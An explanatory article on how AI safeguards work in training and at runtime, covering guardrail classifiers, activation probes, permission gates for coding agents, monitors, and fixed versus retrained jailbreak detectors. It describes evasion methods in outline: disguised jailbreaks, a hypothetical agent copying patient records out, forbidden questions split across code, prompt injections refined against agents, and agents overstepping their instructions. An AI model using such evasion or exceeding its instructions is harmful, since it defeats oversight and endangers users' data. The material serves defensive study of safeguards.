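# Are runtime safety checks fixed too? Training-time safeguards, runtime safeguards and the role of updating

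## Safeguards set in training and safeguards that run in use

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Such models underlie chatbots and agents, which run commands, browse the web and edit files on a user's behalf. Knowledge that helps a pharmacist could also help a poisoner, so the companies that release these systems add safeguards. Writers on AI safety usually sort these into two groups. A training-time safeguard is a constraint on behaviour that the developer builds into the model before release. A runtime check is any mechanism outside the model that inspects or limits its inputs, outputs or actions while people are using it. Training-time safeguards are usually called "static" and runtime checks "adaptive", but whether a runtime check is adaptive depends on how its makers build it and how they maintain it after release.

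### What training puts into a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use, such as a conversation, does not. The first and longest stage of training adjusts the weights to predict enormous quantities of text. This makes the model capable but does little to restrain its behavior, so developers then train it further on how to behave.

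In preference training, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgments, then adjusts the main model's weights towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Another method replaces much of the human marking with written principles. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its own answers against a fixed, human-written "constitution", and the developer trains it on the critiques. Both methods share a weakness because, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes, the training examples are a sparse sample of an effectively unbounded range of conversations.

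Training examples now also include attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model, released in September 2026, on attempts to trick it as well as on plain requests. It also trained the model to apply a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which the company switches on for accounts it rates as high risk. The boundary is in the weights, but OpenAI decides when to apply it after training, so even this first group of safeguards does not depend on training alone.

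### How a guardrail classifier works

Many runtime checks are guardrail classifiers, separate models that label an input or output as allowed or not allowed. *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards), sorts these classifiers by whether they act before, during or after the guarded model's computation (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Each classifier typically produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks or escalates anything that scores at or above a threshold.

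Two error rates describe the result. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the check lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For example, a classifier might screen 10,100 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If it misses 10 of the harmful requests and flags 200 of the harmless ones with the threshold at 0.5, its false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 2%. With the threshold raised to 0.8, the same classifier might miss 25 and flag only 20, so the rates become 25% and 0.2%. Because harmful requests are rare, even a 2% false positive rate means that more than two thirds of the 290 flags at the lower threshold fall on innocent users, which is why developers care so much about fractions of a percent.

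*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made such a classifier. Researchers there further trained a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, on synthetic conversations generated from a constitution. This constitution covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and is separate from the main model's general principles. The researchers then set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a fixed public collection of chats.

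### One request through a deployed system

A hypothetical coding agent has the layers that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, plus the permission gate from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. No product combines them in quite this way, but each part is in use somewhere. A user wants the patient records on a hospital's server and disguises the request as a test of the hospital's backup script.

**Input classifier.** A fast classifier first labels the prompt's topic. OpenAI runs one over all conversations to find those that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. The classifier computes a new score for this prompt, using weights and a threshold that the developer fixed in advance. Server access is close enough to hacking for the classifier to flag the prompt. The flag sends the conversation to a slower check but blocks nothing at this stage.

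The guarded model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from its fixed weights and the text so far. Training makes a refusal likely, but far from certain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of jailbreaks for hacking. If a jailbreak's disguise works, the model starts to comply.

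As a model generates text, a probe can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The simplest probe is one line of arithmetic, which Cunningham and colleagues write as *p* = σ(*W*·*ψ* + *b*). Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in advance, and σ converts the sum into a probability *p* that the exchange is harmful. Only *ψ* and *p* change from one request to the next. In OpenAI's version, a suspicious pattern pauses the text before it reaches the user while a separate check confirms or dismisses the alarm. OpenAI trains and tunes these probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

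**Output classifier.** The flagged conversation also goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model that places the reply in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models trained to apply whatever policy text an operator supplies, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. It also acknowledges that reasoning through a policy is too slow to run on everything, which is why a classifier that needs less compute screens conversations first.

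An output check that examines only the reply is easy to fool, because an attacker can ask the model to replace chemical names with innocent ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used one classifier to evaluate the reply together with the prompt. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system, which used separate input and output classifiers. That is about half the rate, although a count of two is weak evidence for any ratio.

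**Permission gate.** Suppose the reply gets through and includes a command to copy the records to an outside address. A later filter cannot undo a command's effects, so the gate acts before the command runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in which a fixed list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and edits inside the user's project folder also pass. Everything else goes to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reviews only the flagged commands again with written-out reasoning.

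The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three slots, where users can describe their trusted systems, the actions to block and the exceptions. Because the attacker disguised his request as a backup test, it doesn't authorise sending patient records elsewhere, so the gate should block the command.

On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the classifier's quick pass alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and the full gate reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the false negative rate rose from 6.6% with the quick pass to 17% with the full gate. That is roughly nine misses, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistaken something the user said earlier for consent. The alternative is to ask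 a person for approval, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of prompts.

The last layer is the log, which records what happened, and the monitors that read it. A monitor is a runtime check that watches behaviour or internal state and raises an alarm, whether or not it blocks anything. OpenAI runs one alongside Astra's work, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. This monitor can pause or end a conversation, but the company warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. Accounts that collect enough flags go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human, who may restrict or ban them. This may be too late for the hospital, but staff can also use the log to find out that the earlier layers failed. Anthropic drew its 52 test cases from such records, using sessions in which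 an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

### When the inputs change

Every learned part along that path relies on the assumption that the data it meets in use will resemble the data it was trained or calibrated on. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. A threshold that refuses 0.1% of WildChat may refuse a different share of a bank's customer messages, and a laboratory can find out only by measuring again. Cunningham and colleagues remeasured their final system by running it silently on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, warns that as uses and models change, guardrails can miss harmful behaviour or obstruct legitimate use.

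Inputs can shift away from the training data because people start asking about different things, or because attackers deliberately search for inputs unlike anything in that data. One trick that got past Anthropic's older input classifier was to break a forbidden question into fragments, scatter them through a piece of code and have the model put them together.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how large the effect can be. On held-out requests for severe biological misuse, drawn from synthetic data, testers and real traffic, the model scored 94.3% for safety. On a second set in the same category, written by attacker models to break earlier GPT models, it refused 10.3%. The two scores use somewhat different measures, and OpenAI notes that the second set was adversarial by design, so 10.3% does not represent the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Still, both tests used the same model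 weights and no classifier, while the inputs differed.

### The usual contrast

People who build runtime checks tend to introduce them by describing what training does badly. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) write that training-time alignment "can be expensive to iterate" and may not keep pace with new jailbreaks, whereas a runtime defence works as a plug-in layer and leaves the weights unchanged. They are also thinking of companies that rent access to someone else's model and cannot change its weights.

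Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Think Before You Act*. They write that preference training and Constitutional AI "embed behavioral principles into model weights during training", while runtime guardrails work by "intercepting agent actions and evaluating them against predefined rules".

Runtime safeguards also appeal because they are separate from the model. Retraining a model can remove its trained restraint, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a sandbox or a tool permission enforced by the surrounding software can survive retraining, unless the same person controls that software too. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) goes further and calls for safety that does not depend on trusting the model at all.

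Some runtime components are quick to change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to follow a policy on when to ask the user before a risky action. The policy is supplied as text at the start of each conversation, and the first benefit OpenAI lists is that it can update this text rapidly when a problem turns up. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for protecting agents in production, in which new versions of the guardrail are released as reviewed configuration changes without redeploying the underlying infrastructure. In both cases, a person has to notice the need for a change and write it.

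A guardrail can be called "dynamic" and still treat the same prompt in the same way for years. Xu and colleagues use the word for one of their two defences because it takes several steps to analyse a suspicious prompt, and Wang and colleagues use it for guardrails that alter a prompt to make it harmless. Both uses describe what happens within a single request.

A safeguard can run during use without being updated during use. Most guardrails are classifiers that are trained once, after which their weights and threshold stay fixed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) takes this setup as its starting point.

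## What is fixed inside a runtime check

Llama Guard 4, a classifier that Meta released in 2025 for anyone to download, is a useful example for judging the objection that runtime checks are fixed too. It takes in a prompt or a reply and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of whichever of its fourteen harm categories apply. According to the model's documentation, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta cut down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and trained what was left on labelled text and images. On Meta's own English test of model replies, the classifier missed 31% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones.

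A deployed guardrail classifier typically has six parts that somebody has to set. The table describes the work involved in changing each part, not the time, because the time depends on the team.

| Part | When set | Who can change it | What a change takes | What goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Before training | The developer | Collecting and labelling thousands of new examples | Topics, slang and attacks that appeared later are missing |
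| Harm categories | Before training, through the labels | The developer; sometimes the operator, by editing descriptions | A quick edit to a description, but often new examples for a new category | Harms that nobody had listed |
| Weights | During training | The developer, or anyone able to retrain a downloaded copy | A training run and a round of tests | Facts and patterns learned in training |
| Threshold | After training | Usually the operator | Seconds to edit, longer to measure the new error rates | The error rates that justified the number |
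| Written policy or prompt | At deployment | The operator | Writing and testing a text | Rules that no longer match what the operator wants |
| Reference data for detecting drift | At deployment | Whoever runs the monitoring | Collecting a new sample | The picture of normal traffic |

Most classifiers contain no written rule. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups without receiving the policy's text. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. The weights also limit the facts a classifier can use. Llama Guard 4's elections category covers false claims about when and how to vote, but if officials move a polling date after training, the new date is not in the weights. Meta acknowledges that elections, defamation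 and intellectual property may need up-to-date facts.

The list of categories is partly open to change. Operators supply Llama Guard's category descriptions in the prompt and can rewrite them, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. However, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that Meta trains and tests the Llama Guard models within a single policy. LlavaGuard's developers did the same with their similar classifier for images, while advertising it as configurable. An operator who edits the descriptions therefore doesn't know whether the verdicts will change to match.

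A fixed threshold can become outdated when the model behind it changes. OpenAI's moderation service scores content from 0 to 1 in thirteen fixed categories, and customers can set their own cut-offs. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". A cut-off of 0.7 chosen last year may now block a different share of messages. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a post on the blog tianpan.co, suggests that many teams would not notice, because they treat a guardrail like a configuration file, "set once, never monitored", though this is one practitioner's impression rather than a survey finding.

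Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, also freeze guardrails themselves. They edit a working draft and then deploy a version of it, which AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines as a "snapshot" of the draft.

Even the reference data used to detect change can be out of date. AWS advises customers to begin monitoring with a dataset of expected inputs and outputs, which the software compares with current traffic. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, recommends taking reference data from the training data in most cases, but customers can also use a rolling window of recent weeks or months. A fixed sample eventually stops matching current traffic. A rolling window avoids that problem but can miss slow change, because the reference data changes along with the traffic.

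### Why a frozen classifier is a fixed constraint

Wang and colleagues define a guardrail by its assessment function, which takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". For a classifier with a threshold, the function looks like this:

verdict(*x*) = block if *f*(*x*; *θ*, *π*) ≥ *τ*, and allow otherwise.

Here *x* is the content, *f* computes the score, *θ* stands for the weights, *π* for the policy text or category list (if there is one) and *τ* for the threshold. The argument then goes as follows:

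1. Once *θ*, *π* and *τ* are frozen, the verdict depends on *x* alone. The classifier is a fixed function from inputs to verdicts.
2. A frozen model is a fixed function too. At given settings, it assigns each possible reply to a prompt a probability, including the refusals, and it will assign the same probabilities next year.
3. Computing a verdict on a new input leaves *θ*, *π* and *τ* as they were.
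4. So a frozen guardrail is a fixed constraint on the system, just as trained-in restraint is.

A runtime check and the model it guards both compute their outputs from the actual prompt, so responding to the actual case does not distinguish the check from a model whose training had to anticipate that case. Repeating a request is a better test. Suppose a disguised request scores 0.3 against a threshold of 0.5 and gets through. If the attacker sends it again tomorrow, it will score 0.3 again, and it will still score 0.3 after a thousand other people have copied it. Scoring a request does not change how the check scores the next one or where its threshold is set.

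There are two good reasons to install a runtime check, and both apply even if the check is completely frozen. The check can use information that did not exist during training, such as the model's finished reply or the command an agent is about to run. It can also catch what the guarded model misses, provided that the two don't fail on the same inputs.

Checks with memory are a harder case because they can give the same message different verdicts on different days. Wang and colleagues distinguish guardrails that assess a single prompt or reply from session-level ones, which assess the whole conversation, and some companies count flags per account over months. But the history is part of the input *x*, so the rule itself stays fixed. For example, a system that bans accounts after ten flags keeps that limit however many accounts it bans.

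"Fixed" is too coarse a description of a whole runtime check, because different people may control *θ*, *π* and *τ* and may change them at different times. A customer of OpenAI's moderation service controls the threshold but not the weights, which OpenAI can replace at any time. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard has weights that stay the same and a policy that they can rewrite whenever they like. Calling either system static or adaptive therefore requires saying which part is meant and who can change it.

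### Guardrails that take a written policy

gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges content against an operator's own policy, grew out of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained the tool by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The company can update a policy there in less time than it would need to retrain a classifier. When it releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. The flexibility is expensive, however: in some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing.

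An editable policy is useful only if the verdicts change when the text does. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking content that broke a rule in a supplied list and removing only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply user-written rules, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. Qwen3-4B was poor at finding violations even with the full list, so part of its 64% may come from answering "safe" too often. Still, DynaGuard's result suggests that it flagged much of this content because it resembled harmful material from training. Reordering the rules without changing their meaning also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

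Longer policies are difficult in a different way because their rules interact. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. The easiest policies contain only independent rules. The middle ones add exceptions and conditions, such as a requirement for written consent that applies only if a user wants location data for research. The hardest express similar rules through invented concepts, to imitate a policy written after the model's training ended.

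GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the test, got the list of broken rules exactly right in 54.0% of the easiest cases, 35.3% of those with exceptions and 12.9% of the hardest. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. An exact match is a strict standard when an average conversation breaks about six rules, and few real policies consist of invented concepts. But exceptions and conditions, which are common in real policies, caused the drop from 38.6% to 2.0%.

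Much of that collapse was avoidable. When gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted for it, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This method requires a separate judgment for each rule, and those policies average 29 rules. On the invented concepts, the model still scored only 8.0%.

The most direct test of how models handle a changed policy is *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses images. It contains 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is acceptable under some combinations of policies and not others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a nude photograph that a family platform would block. The Policy Shift Score is calculated from pairs of cases that have the same image but opposite right answers, and a model gets credit for a pair only if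 it judges both cases correctly. A model that blocks everything scores zero because it gets only one case in each pair right.

Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guardrail that writes out its reasoning, scored 3.2 even though its F1 was 59.2. F1 is a standard measure that combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and someone who looked only at F1 might have judged the guardrail usable. The general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did better, scoring 45.5 and 50.6.

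Song and colleagues then trained their own guardrail, PolicyShiftGuard, whose larger version scored 72.1. They showed it the same image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it, and penalised it by

max(0, *m* − [*s*(blocking) − *s*(permitting)]),

where *s* is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy and *m* is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least *m*. Without this term, the model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, so extra training examples alone did not produce the improvement.

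The skill carried over only partly to new policies. PolicyShiftGuard was 86.3% accurate on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 69.9% accurate on held-out policies, while people scored 88% and 90%. Gemini 3 Flash, without the special training, reached 78.3% on the held-out policies, although it got fewer of the flips right. Operators can change the policy given to this sort of guardrail, but its ability to apply that policy comes from training and is fixed in its weights. Operators who rewrite a policy therefore need to test the new text both on cases whose answers should change and on cases whose answers should stay the same.

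### Automatic tuning around a frozen model

Software can also adjust prompts and filters without changing the model's weights. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) combined a frozen model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with four optional safety instructions and a harm classifier that could be off or set to a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. He tested each of the 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. He then searched the same combinations with Optuna, a program that uses the scores of the settings it has tried to choose which to try next. It found combinations about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time.

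The safety results are less impressive. The measured success rate of jailbreaks was 98% with no protection and around 90% with the filter on. But the same classifier filtered and graded the replies, so any harmful reply it failed to recognise would pass the filter and be left out of the success rate. The 90% is also hard to interpret, because a classifier that replaces every reply it scores above 0.5 should mark few of the remaining replies as harmful. One likely explanation is that it judges the prompt and reply together, so it still flags a hostile prompt after the filter has replaced the reply with a refusal.

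The study does show that a program can search for good settings using few resources. The search can choose only among the options it has been given, so it cannot train the classifier to recognise a new attack. It also stops once it has chosen the best option. The tuned guardrail is then as fixed as one set by hand, unless someone runs the search again with new test cases.

### Three changes around a fixed check

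A check can get worse while its parts stay the same, because the inputs, the model it guards or the policy may change. For example, a gaming forum might use a frozen classifier to remove posts that help players cheat and to screen its own chatbot's replies. That classifier could get worse if the posts, the chatbot or the forum's rules changed.

**The inputs** can change, as when players discover a new cheat and invent slang for it. Seldon's *Drift Detection* warns that after such a distribution shift, accuracy on held-out test data no longer predicts accuracy in use. The forum then needs new examples, and needs them sooner if cheaters are looking for wording that the classifier misses.

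**The guarded model.** The forum moves its chatbot to a newer model, which writes longer replies in a different style. These replies are half of what the classifier screens, so the forum has to measure the error rates again and perhaps reset the threshold, even though the players' posts haven't changed. Any probe would probably need retraining too.

If the forum changes its policy to allow cheats in single-player games, some of yesterday's correct flags become false positives, even though the posts and their scores are the same. Software that compares traffic with a reference sample will raise no alarm, because the traffic has not changed. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on examples it had published in 2022. Its rules had changed since then, so it had to adapt one of its current policies for the test. The examples alone would not have revealed the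 problem, so the update had to start with someone who knew that the rules were different.

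## When attacks change: a fixed detector and a retrained one compared

Researchers have measured how much a detector's performance drops when its inputs change. One method is to train a detector, freeze one copy, retrain another at regular intervals and run both on the same traffic in date order. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

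### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Each jailbreak combines a prepared text, called the exploit, with a harmful request that a user pastes into it. About 900 of the exploits came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. Visitors to the website JailbreakChat could once vote on exploits, and archived copies of the site show how the votes for 76 of them changed over the year. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. This imitates how exploits spread among users, but nobody recorded those 3,000 prompts in real use. The harmless prompts are real ones from WildChat.

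The detector was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, which the researchers trained further on human-labelled prompts from the first month. It scored each prompt before the guarded model answered. The frozen copy missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole test period, it missed 4.2%, compared with 0.3% for a copy retrained every week, when both flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

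Even so, the frozen copy did much better than Meta's Prompt Guard, a ready-made detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, the frozen copy missed 2.0% of the jailbreaks and Prompt Guard missed 13.1%. Prompt Guard is a far smaller model, which explains some of the gap, but the frozen copy had trained on a month of data from the same traffic, which probably helped a great deal.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

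Labelling every week's traffic by hand would cost too much, so Piet and colleagues used self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains the detector on them.
2. For a week, the detector labels each new prompt as a jailbreak or as harmless.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training set and treats the detector's labels as correct.
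4. The developer trains a new detector on the whole set. It takes over for the following week, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Retraining a detector on its own labels sounds circular, and it works only if attacks change gradually. Suppose a new exploit shares half its phrases with an old one and scores 0.8, against a threshold of 0.5. The detector labels it a jailbreak, and after retraining, the new phrases also raise a prompt's score. A third exploit that shares only those newer phrases might now score 0.8, where the original detector would have given it 0.3. But if attackers had gone straight to the third exploit, the detector would have labelled it harmless, and the next round of training would have reinforced the mistake.

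In the main experiment, the drift was slow enough that retraining on the detector's own labels did as well as retraining on human labels, with 0.3% of attacks missed in both cases. Piet and colleagues then made the conditions harder. The table gives false negative rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | Frozen | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
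| One week of starting data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting data, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting data, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Smaller model, one month of data, weekly retraining | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Only a final layer trained, one month of data, weekly retraining | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

Retraining on human labels helped in every set-up. Retraining on the detector's own labels left it worse than the frozen copy in four of the six, although the researchers ran each of these variants only once, so a gap of half a point means little. The result also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7% for the detector that started with one week of data, while retraining it every two months brought no gain.

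An attempt to save computing power also made the detector worse. When the researchers retrained it on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of attacks instead of 0.2%. Those prompts probably also have the most wrong labels.

The retrained detector did well in the main experiment partly because of how the data was made. The 3,000 jailbreaks were drawn from only 76 exploits, so each exploit appears about 39 times on average, and the detector had often trained on an earlier copy of the text it was scoring. Real users also copy popular jailbreaks, so the experiment is a fair test for recycled attacks, but it is a weaker test for attacks that people write themselves.

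### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

For attacks too new for self-training, Piet and colleagues built a second check, the active monitor. It ignores how a prompt is worded and tests whether the prompt can make a model misbehave:

1. A moderation service screens the guarded model's replies, and only prompts that produced a harmful reply go further.
2. A language model separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request inside it.
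3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the exploit, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

The variety matters because some prompts get a harmful answer without being general-purpose jailbreaks. For example, a long story written to extract one particular answer will tend to produce the same kind of harm ten times over.

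On the dated traffic, the active monitor was less accurate than the retrained detector. It missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with a false positive rate of 1%. It did better on two families of computer-generated attacks that are not in the dataset, catching 51% of the successful attacks in one family and 79% in the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. Because the monitor needs a finished reply and ten further trials, it is better suited to alerting analysts than to blocking prompts. The analysts could then add the attacks it finds to the detector's training set.

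The active monitor is itself a fixed check. Its accuracy held steady over the ten months, although nobody retrained it and its ten requests and moderation service stayed the same. The wording of exploits changed over the year, but a successful exploit still had to produce harmful answers. How fast a fixed check goes out of date therefore depends on what it measures. The monitor would still lose accuracy if a new kind of harm appeared that the moderation service could not recognise.

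### Attackers who react and labels that change

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The drift in their data comes from changing fashions and from users looking for tricks that still work on the guarded models. An attacker who wanted to beat the detector could try one wording after another until one passed, and could finish long before the next weekly retraining.

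Research on other attacks suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injections in *BrowseSafe++*. These are instructions planted in web pages to hijack an AI agent that reads them. Some injections worked on only a few percent of tasks when the researchers replayed them unchanged. After a program revised them using feedback from the agent, their success rate averaged 79% across the agents and reached 95% for one. These figures describe attacks on agents, but anyone who can query a detector can use the same trial and error against it.

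*REPLICANT* (2026) similarly found that retraining a malware detector helped more against drift than against deliberate evasion. Retraining on newly labelled samples raised a score for accuracy over time from 26.7 to 49.8, but attack programs trained to evade the detector still succeeded 98.2% of the time, down from 99.9%.

The experiment also assumes that the correct label for a prompt never changes. In the paper's notation, *p*(*x*), the mix of prompts, may shift, while *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label for a given prompt, stays fixed. A policy change like the forum's decision to allow single-player cheats breaks this assumption. A self-trained detector would keep flagging those cheats, because every new label would come from a detector trained under the old rules. Someone would have to relabel the old examples before retraining the detector.

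The data is also old. In 2023 a typical jailbreak was a long role-playing script pasted into a single message, and the dataset leaves out attacks spread over several messages. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work in 2026, when many attacks target agents.

Chen and colleagues have much newer data, 30,552 distinct injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. They sorted these by type of attack, position on the page and goal. By the end of 2025, 481 combinations had appeared, and the next three quarters added 42, 72 and 19 more. One type, in which the text tries to give the agent a new role, grew from 21% of injections in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026.

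That looks like gradual drift, which retraining can follow. But the researchers found the injections with a classifier and a list of 25 text patterns, so any that escaped both are missing, and a detector would not necessarily miss a new combination. They point out that because the attacks are dated, a detector can be tested on those observed after a chosen cutoff. A repeat of the 2023 comparison would need that kind of test.

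Another malware example offers a closer parallel. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector trained on the first three months of a 14-month collection and tested on each later month. In the last two months, the fixed version caught 96.2% of malware and a version retrained monthly caught 99.5%, a gap about as large as the one for jailbreaks. Malware from families not in the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples, and the fixed detector was worse at catching it.

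The false positive rate also drifted. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A team that watched only AUC, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks harmful items above harmless ones, would have missed this, because AUC never fell below 0.9986 out of 1. The jailbreak comparison avoids the problem by comparing the detectors at equal false positive rates, but an operator who sets thresholds from past traffic cannot guarantee those rates.

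### Updating when something unfamiliar arrives

Weekly retraining happens whether or not the attacks have changed. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a guardrail that updates when it meets an unfamiliar prompt. Some of the researchers work at Transurban, a toll-road operator that needs to protect its customer-service chatbot.

The paper's first experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts and three disguised versions of each. It caught 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of those disguised with an innocent-looking template, 20% of those disguised as computer code and 12% of those disguised with a text encoding. The paper compares the 12% with the 95% accuracy reported for similar guardrails, but the 95% comes from elsewhere, and on the same requests the rate fell from 72% to 12%. Because the disguises are undated, the experiment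 measures how a guardrail handles unfamiliar forms but gives little evidence of how quickly it becomes outdated.

AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller classifier, built on the 137-million-parameter model GPT-2. To decide whether a prompt is unfamiliar, it computes

*d*(*x*) = min over *c* of √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_*c*)].

Here *f*(*x*) is a list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, and *μ*_*c* is the average of those lists for class *c*, either safe or unsafe. Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together, so a deviation in an unusual direction counts for more. The formula gives the prompt's distance to the nearer class. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training prompts.

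The researchers tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten techniques and on 954 ordinary prompts, some of them harmful. The detector of unfamiliar prompts found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, which gives an F1 of 96.1%. These percentages imply that it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts (3.5%). Its training data included 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, which may have made the test easier.

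Each flagged prompt triggers an update step, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two steps (two prompts) to reach its best detection rate on a new technique, and the slowest technique needed 38. Llama Guard needed a median of four with the same method. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the ordinary prompts was almost unchanged at 85%, whereas retraining all of its weights left it at 80%. In a further test, one copy learned all ten techniques in sequence. Its detection rate on each technique was 100%, measured just after it had trained on that technique.

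These results are less impressive than they look because every jailbreak in the test was harmful, so a guardrail that blocked all strange text would also have scored 100%. One of the ten techniques is translation into Zulu, and the experiment does not show how the updated guardrail would treat an ordinary question in Zulu. The update tests also used only jailbreaks that the detector had already recognised as unfamiliar.

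Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, later tried AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past a commercial guardrail between April and June 2026. On two of them, both kinds of misinformation, it flagged nothing as unfamiliar and so never updated. The researchers explain that the sentences were ordinary and only the content was new. On the other four, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples. The researchers were promoting a rival system, described later with other guardrails that companies update in production, but their explanation is convincing.

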